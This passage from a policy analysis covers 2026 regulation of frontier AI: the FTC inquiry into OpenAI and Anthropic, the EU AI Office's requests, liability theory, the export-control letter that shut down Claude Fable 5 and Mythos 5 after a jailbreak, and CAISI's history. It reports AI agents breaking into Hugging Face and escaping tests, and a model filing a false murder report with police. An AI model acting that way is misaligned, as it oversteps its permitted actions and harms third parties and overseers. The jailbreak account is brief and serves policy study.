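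An order against one company could still achieve a lot. FTC orders ordinarily last 20 years, and those on data security often require regular outside assessments. A similar order against an AI developer would resemble the audit clause of the White House Accord, but breaking the order could lead to fines.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, a research group both companies had used to examine their agents' break-ins.

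On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public the same day, and warned investors that the inquiry could bring large costs and force it to change the design of its models.

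Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Reuters called the inquiry the first official US enforcement action over rogue AI agents. The word "enforcement" overstates what was a request for evidence. By early November the FTC had neither sued a company nor accused one of breaking the law.

If the FTC sues, a case over the marketing material may be easier, because a false claim about safety is ordinary deception. The break-ins are harder to fit into consumer law, because OpenAI's agents attacked a business, Hugging Face, and the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable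 if the test leads to a hack. He also said that the logs showed the systems following instructions. If that is right, the developer looks like any other company that ran a dangerous test carelessly. If the agents went well beyond their instructions, the case would depend on the unsettled question of what precautions a careful developer would have taken.

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a body with no regulatory powers of its own has a regulator's powers within reach. No statute backs the force's demand that companies report incidents immediately, but the companies know that one of the officials making it can subpoena them. They received the FTC's document demands the day before the force adopted its charter.

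Ferguson's two jobs can also conflict. In November the task force discussed sparing companies legal consequences for reporting attacks, while the FTC was collecting evidence about incidents for a possible lawsuit. A company's lawyers may reasonably ask whether Ferguson would use its report against it at the FTC. A formal rule on what the FTC may do with such reports would help, and the FTC could issue one without Congress, at least for its own cases.

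The FTC's steps so far are weak evidence that the administration is singling out Anthropic, though the suspicion is reasonable given the government's other action against the company that year. Some reports present the inquiry as evidence of such targeting. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny. But the article also quotes an FTC spokesperson who said that people at other AI companies, whom the spokesperson did not name, had received such demands too. OpenAI got the same kind of document request as Anthropic on the same day.

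### What is left of independence

Such suspicions are harder to dismiss now that the president controls the FTC more directly. On 18 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which told independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review and to consult it on their priorities. It also bound officials throughout the executive branch to his and the attorney general's reading of the law. If Trump decided that an agent's break-in was not an "unfair practice", FTC lawyers could not argue otherwise for the government. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

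The president dismissed the two FTC commissioners, both Democrats, the next month, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court ruled for him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and on which Congress had modelled many other agencies. The majority argued that officials who are free of the president often end up in "increased subservience to congressional direction" rather than becoming neutral experts. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left courts to guess which other officials had lost their protection.

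By December 2026 the FTC had two of its five members, both Republicans. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that Trump had nominated a third Republican, Chris Mufarrige, who already runs the agency's consumer protection work. No law requires Trump to fill the other two seats. The agency therefore had no commissioner from the opposing party who could publish a dissent or tell Congress that an investigation looked political.

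The Rytr case suggests how a change in control of the FTC can affect AI policy. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC's Democratic majority accused the company of helping users to deceive people and obtained an order that stopped it from offering the service. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the FTC to reconsider orders that burdened innovation, and that December the agency cancelled Rytr's. The order had lasted about a year, whereas such orders ordinarily last 20. The agency might have cancelled it without pressure from the White House, though, because Ferguson had voted against the case as a commissioner in 2024.

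A smaller sign of alignment is the FTC's wording. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* notes that the orders use Trump's term "Super Intelligence".

An agency that loses its independence keeps much of what makes it useful. The FTC still has its statutes, investigators and files, and it must still persuade judges. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules such as the Administrative Procedure Act, so Congress can still set the procedures a regulator must follow, even if it cannot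 protect the regulator's leaders from removal.

The power to dismiss also has drawbacks for a president. In the delegation model it lets him bring b closer to 0, but experts may leave or never apply if their work depends on his favour. Sean Gailmard and John Patty made the related argument in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) that officials invest in learning a subject when they expect to stay and to have some say over policy. Suppose, with V still at 3, that an agency at b = 1 removes 80 per cent of the uncertainty, so the president loses 1.6. If he replaces its leaders and b falls to 0.5, but k falls from 0.8 to 0.4, he loses 2.05, which makes the more loyal agency worse by his own standard.

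### The European Union's AI Office

American supporters of a regulator want a law written for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office already has. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations, must also test those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

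Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider for a breach without first issuing an order, up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

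| | FTC | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must do | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Meet listed duties for general-purpose models |
| Incident reports | No general duty | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Access to a model | Through an investigation or court order | Its own evaluation under the act |
| Fine for a first breach | Usually none | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
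| Who controls it | The president can dismiss commissioners | The European Commission |

The office used its powers within a month. In late August it sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set required more than 30 companies to explain their training data and how they respect copyright. The other required developers of some of the most advanced models to describe their security, their outside testing and how they monitor models after release. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

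On 6 November the office sent the two American companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator can punish a company for hiding an incident it was legally required to report, but the company cannot report an incident it never noticed. Developers would have to keep and search better logs to detect such incidents.

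It is also unclear whether the act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and agents caused several of the break-ins during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The official's reading would stop developers from avoiding the act by doing their most dangerous work before release, but the EU's courts would have to decide whether the text supports it.

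Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had sent only requests for information, although some news outlets were already calling them an investigation. Four months after gaining its new powers, the office had not fined anyone. The FTC, using a 1914 law, had got just as far in about the same time.

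That similarity weakens the claim that a specialised regulator will act faster. The regulator's advantage may come later, when officials have to name the duty a company broke. The AI Office can cite a listed duty to assess risks or report incidents, while the FTC must first persuade a judge that a broad ban on unfair practices includes such a duty.

The AI Office is not insulated from politics either. It answers to commissioners who also negotiate with the US on trade, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the Commission delays its decision, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the reasons are legal or diplomatic.

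### Whether existing agencies and courts are enough

Ferguson said in early September that there were already more than enough laws for AI, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. Events in 2026 partly support him. The FTC could open an inquiry without a new statute, and BIS had used export law to take two Anthropic models off the market. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety for children. Someone who is harmed can also sue for negligence, an old doctrine that courts can apply to new products without waiting for Congress.

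Liability has an advantage over regulation because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its models best. A regulator might keep requiring a test that is no longer useful, while a developer that expects to pay for any damage its models cause has a reason to keep looking for better tests.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs often favour liability. Regulation does better when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, or when nobody would sue it.

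Both of the points that favour regulation apply to frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but no company could compensate the victims of an attack that shut down a country's hospitals, or of a biological weapon made with AI's help. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed letting courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become disasters, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to. Judges would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which is hard to prove at trial.

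Victims may not sue either, sometimes because they do not know whom to blame or have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. According to Infobae, Anthropic revealed in October that one of its models had sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The police lost some time, and they had little chance of tracing the report to a test until Anthropic disclosed the incident. Criminal law also has a gap, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that intention if an agent broke in on its own initiative.

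Shavell concluded that liability and regulation generally work better together than either does alone. For frontier AI, his reasoning suggests a regulator that enforces a few duties on developers: keeping logs of what agents do, reporting break-ins promptly, and letting outsiders test the most capable models. Victims could use the resulting records in court, and developers would still make most engineering decisions themselves.

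## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two AI models it had released three days earlier, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off worldwide. Lutnick used a statutory power of BIS, a standing regulator, but he did so in a letter that the government did not publish, about a day after a private warning reached the administration. The case is hard to classify as either presidential or agency government because it combined an agency's legal authority with the speed and secrecy of a White House decision.

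### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests related to hacking.

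Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. That covered some of Anthropic's own employees and foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

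Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to do so. Others have repeated the figure, but it seems to come from that source. Anthropic wrote only that the order took effect immediately.

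Lutnick then changed the requirement in two further letters.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who uses a model, because Commerce could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls and 19 days after the shutdown.

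### The warning from Amazon

The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information its safeguards should have blocked, which is known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, though one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

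Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. Sacks wrote afterwards that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). But Nolan's source said nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand.

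Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have demanded action on the jailbreak without explaining why it threatened national security. Anthropic complained that day that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, officials took only days to reverse a judgement they had spent longer making.

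The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

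Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

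Anthropic had a stake in the result of its tests, but outsiders could check much of it by giving the same tasks to rival models. The tests suggest that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't rule out that a similar technique could unlock more of what Mythos 5 can do. Officials could not have ruled that out on the Friday either, which is the best argument for acting first and investigating later.

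The government published no evidence of its own with the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported a worldwide block, unless its first assessment was very different.

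### How an "is informed" letter works

Exporters usually learn from published rules whether they need a licence, which depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. But BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it directly, which is why lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter.

1. Officials decide that certain exports carry a risk named in the regulations, such as use by a foreign military.
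2. BIS notifies the company in writing, usually in confidence, and the requirement binds it at once.
3. The company stops the exports or applies for a licence.
4. If it applies, Commerce reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments.
5. The requirement stays in force until BIS changes or withdraws it.

BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips there, and BIS published a general rule that October. A letter is useful here because it stops shipments while officials write a rule that covers every seller.

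Lutnick's order to Anthropic was not based on a published rule, and nobody outside the government could comment on it before it was issued. It also skipped interagency review. Kessler testified that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for a letter as for a licence, and that no such process was required. Other departments would have had a say only if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

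However, a license application was unlikely to succeed. Under the regulation that Lutnick cited, published by BIS, officials review applications with "a presumption of denial". Anthropic instead got its models back by negotiating with officials almost daily, outside the licensing procedure.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Because the letter was secret, early commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's article, for instance, discusses Commerce's power over exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. After copies leaked, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two different grounds, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the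 same two.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. A typical prohibited user is the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Lutnick applied the rule to foreigners from every country, including allies. Commerce could answer that a Chinese officer can open an account from anywhere, so a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. That argument is reasonable for a model open to the public, but weaker for a British engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

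Section 4817 raises a procedural problem. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, it requires the president to run an interagency process to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The process must "include a notice and comment period". Commerce may then control the technologies identified, including by "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore authorised letters, but for technologies that had already gone through the process.

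Kessler's answer about interagency review leaves this question open, because he was explaining why a single letter needs no sign-off, whereas the statute requires agencies to identify the technology first. Commerce's best reply may be that in 2018 it invited public comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But such a general list probably did not identify two models released eight years later. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so there was no earlier practice to follow.

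Section 4817 also contains an exception that could help a company in Anthropic's position. It forbids Commerce from using the section to control technology covered by the exemption in US sanctions law for "informational materials", such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review, by contrast, treats this exemption as a limit that sanctions law has and the export regulations lack. If a court held that a model's answers were informational materials, Commerce might be unable to use section 4817 and have to rely on the military-intelligence rule alone.

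### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

An export-control letter, however well drafted, can control only exports and related transfers. Under the regulations, these include sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Fable 5 runs on remote servers, and the model stays there when a user in Paris types a question and receives an answer.

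Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible but thinks it depends on what Commerce meant to control. The easiest case is the model's weights, because giving a foreign employee a copy could well count as releasing technology. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to the weights would not have required a public shutdown. It might also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from repairing the safeguards that worried officials.

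Commerce could also argue that some answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, named no controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make, and covered answers to questions nobody had asked yet.

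The broadest theory is that access alone is an export. Its supporters can point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability, keeping the weights in America protects less than it seems to.

BIS's past positions are the main evidence against that theory. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The regulations also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct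 the source code from it. Distillation is a similar kind of laborious reconstruction.

Opponents also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had that power. The argument has some merit, but a 2026 vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law.

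On balance, Commerce had a fair case for controlling the models' weights, an arguable case for controlling some dangerous answers, and a poor case for blocking all foreigners from using the models. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court little reason to decide whether it did.

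### Congress asks for the standard

On 18 June two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they posed 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them, and who could restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817.

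These questions mattered more because of Anthropic's other dispute with the government. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. That would justify treating Anthropic differently if the jailbreak had exposed abilities that only Mythos had, but Anthropic's tests suggest it did not. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had good reason to single out Anthropic or was punishing it.

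Members returned to the subject when Kessler testified on BIS's budget on 14 July. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. BIS was seeking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which gave Congress some leverage over future cases. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

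### The terms of withdrawal

Lutnick addressed the letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three Anthropic commitments recorded in the letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider and reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no test for changed circumstances and provides no hearing or appeal.

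Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The order therefore changed the product, but the public benefit depends on how dangerous the original technique was, which the two sides never resolved.

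Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to government control. It wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived, provided the law guarded against favouritism.

### Speed, error and accountability

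Officials acted on Amazon's warning in about a day, then took 18 days to reverse that action. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers Mythos's full hacking ability, a rule that took a year to write would have come too late. Trump's order of 2 June didn't help either, because its framework for testing models was voluntary and did not yet exist. The letter was probably the government's fastest legal way to stop a model.

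The same speed made an error more likely and more damaging. Officials had little time to check whether weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic says it was able to test at least eight of them. Officials also either failed to foresee that a ban on foreigners would cut off Americans or accepted it. Those who lost access included security teams that used the models to find flaws before attackers did. Politicians abroad took the shutdown as a warning about dependence on American technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

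A published measure would have been slower than a letter but could still have been fairly quick. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category in its export regulations, to publish technical criteria for models of concern. Every developer would then have known what the government considered too dangerous, and members of Congress could have compared the criteria with the evidence. BIS could have sent a letter first and published the criteria within weeks, as it did with chips in 2022.

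Lutnick answered to Trump throughout, and Congress could question Kessler a month later. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it and someone gave reporters the letter. A smaller company that wanted to keep good relations with Commerce might have stayed silent.

### Use of the power since June

No second letter restricting an AI model seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because it normally keeps these letters confidential. But BIS may not need to send many. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can restrict a model if its maker ignores the voluntary route in Trump's order.

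OpenAI's behaviour fits that explanation. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step towards wider release. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, but it may also have had its own reasons for caution, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it with a letter.

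The export-control power is also poorly suited to some of the dangers that followed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, so keeping foreign customers away from the model would not have prevented the break-in.

BIS returned to remote access in November, with its rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The rule covers chips and servers but not AI models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. BIS thus controls remote use through the sale of hardware, without having to claim that access itself is an export. It also gave itself a new power to inform individual companies that they need a licence. This time it published the rule and invited comments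 for 60 days, although the rule took effect immediately.

The November rule also originated partly outside the agency. Congress gave export controls to Commerce, and BIS will enforce the rule, but the BIS press release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy (BIS, 2026).

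## How temporary AI safety bodies became permanent offices

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in the first two days of November 2023. The British institute replaced a temporary task force close to the prime minister. The American one was a new office in the Commerce Department. President Biden had just assigned that department a large share of the work in his executive order on AI. In late 2026 both offices were still testing frontier models, although the governing party had changed in both countries and each office had dropped the word "safety" from its name.

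Both offices are permanent only in a loose sense. Each belongs to a permanent department and has its own staff and annual funding, but neither is established by statute, so the minister in charge could close it without the legislature's approval. An office can also survive after losing the work it was created to do, which may continue elsewhere. For these two offices, that work was mainly testing models before release, publishing the results and advising the officials who decide how to respond.

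### The US institute from Biden to Trump

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, its standards agency, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide, became director in February 2024. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists five people who joined the leadership that April, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who became head of AI safety. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute in 2024.

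In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary agreements to let the institute test major new models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks against the model's built-in safeguards, and most worked.

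The institute also formed a temporary body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, so that specialists from the Defense and Energy departments, the NSA and other agencies could test models together.

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 and Kelly left in February, but the institute stayed open because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". It would still test models, write voluntary guidance and sign agreements with developers.

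Its stated purpose changed more. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, notes that the old institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety with universities and civil society, whereas Lutnick called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. He also told it to compare American and foreign models, look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome" regulation by other governments. Oduro works on policy at Data & Society, a research institute, and had pressed the old institute to do more about bias and discrimination. Lutnick ended the institute's work on those subjects, which by her account had often been poor even under Biden.

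Lutnick kept most of the technical work. The TRAINS Taskforce was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and Christiano was still head of AI safety that summer. Congress kept the yearly allocation at $10 million, while developers released more models that could do more harm.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

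Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job before his exit. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (23 April 2026) describes a change of plan about whom to appoint. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says he was hired and then fired within days.

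Burns probably took up the post, as most accounts agree, though several may rely on the *Post*'s reporting. They also agree that his former employer was the problem. Anyone who understands frontier models well enough to run CAISI has likely worked for one of the companies it tests, so a rule excluding such people would leave few candidates.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him the same week. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. The explanations for his departure also conflict. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, while NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration had given no reason. In an August letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China,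 wrote that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Khanna's claim about Fall is poorly supported. Elsewhere in the letter he writes that Fall resigned, and two of the articles he cites for the claim describe events before Fall left. The official explanation isn't very convincing either. In April a Commerce spokesman announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. The statement quoted by The Daily Signal didn't describe the appointment as temporary. If the department had planned a short appointment, it also had three months to find a successor.

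Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November AP reported that Raman was still doing both jobs. He can keep CAISI running, but he also has to manage the rest of NIST, and an acting head is in a weak position to argue with a cabinet secretary.

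No statute protected Burns or Fall, so Lutnick could dismiss either of them if the president wanted him to.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI kept testing models through these changes and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. That month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had prioritized rapid innovation. Later in May, Commerce removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. There is no sign that any of the three companies withdrew. Developers can still send models to CAISI without announcing it publicly, but outsiders can no longer look up what they agreed to.

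In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June order. This account, attributed to unnamed sources, comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Amrith Ramkumar's original report, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow" (*Wall Street Journal*, 9 June). AP later made the broader statement that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research".

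CAISI has published at least three things since then:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report;
- a joint assessment with the British institute, in July, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot;
- a guide to preparing for incidents while training and testing models, which NIST lists under the name that CAISI took in the autumn.

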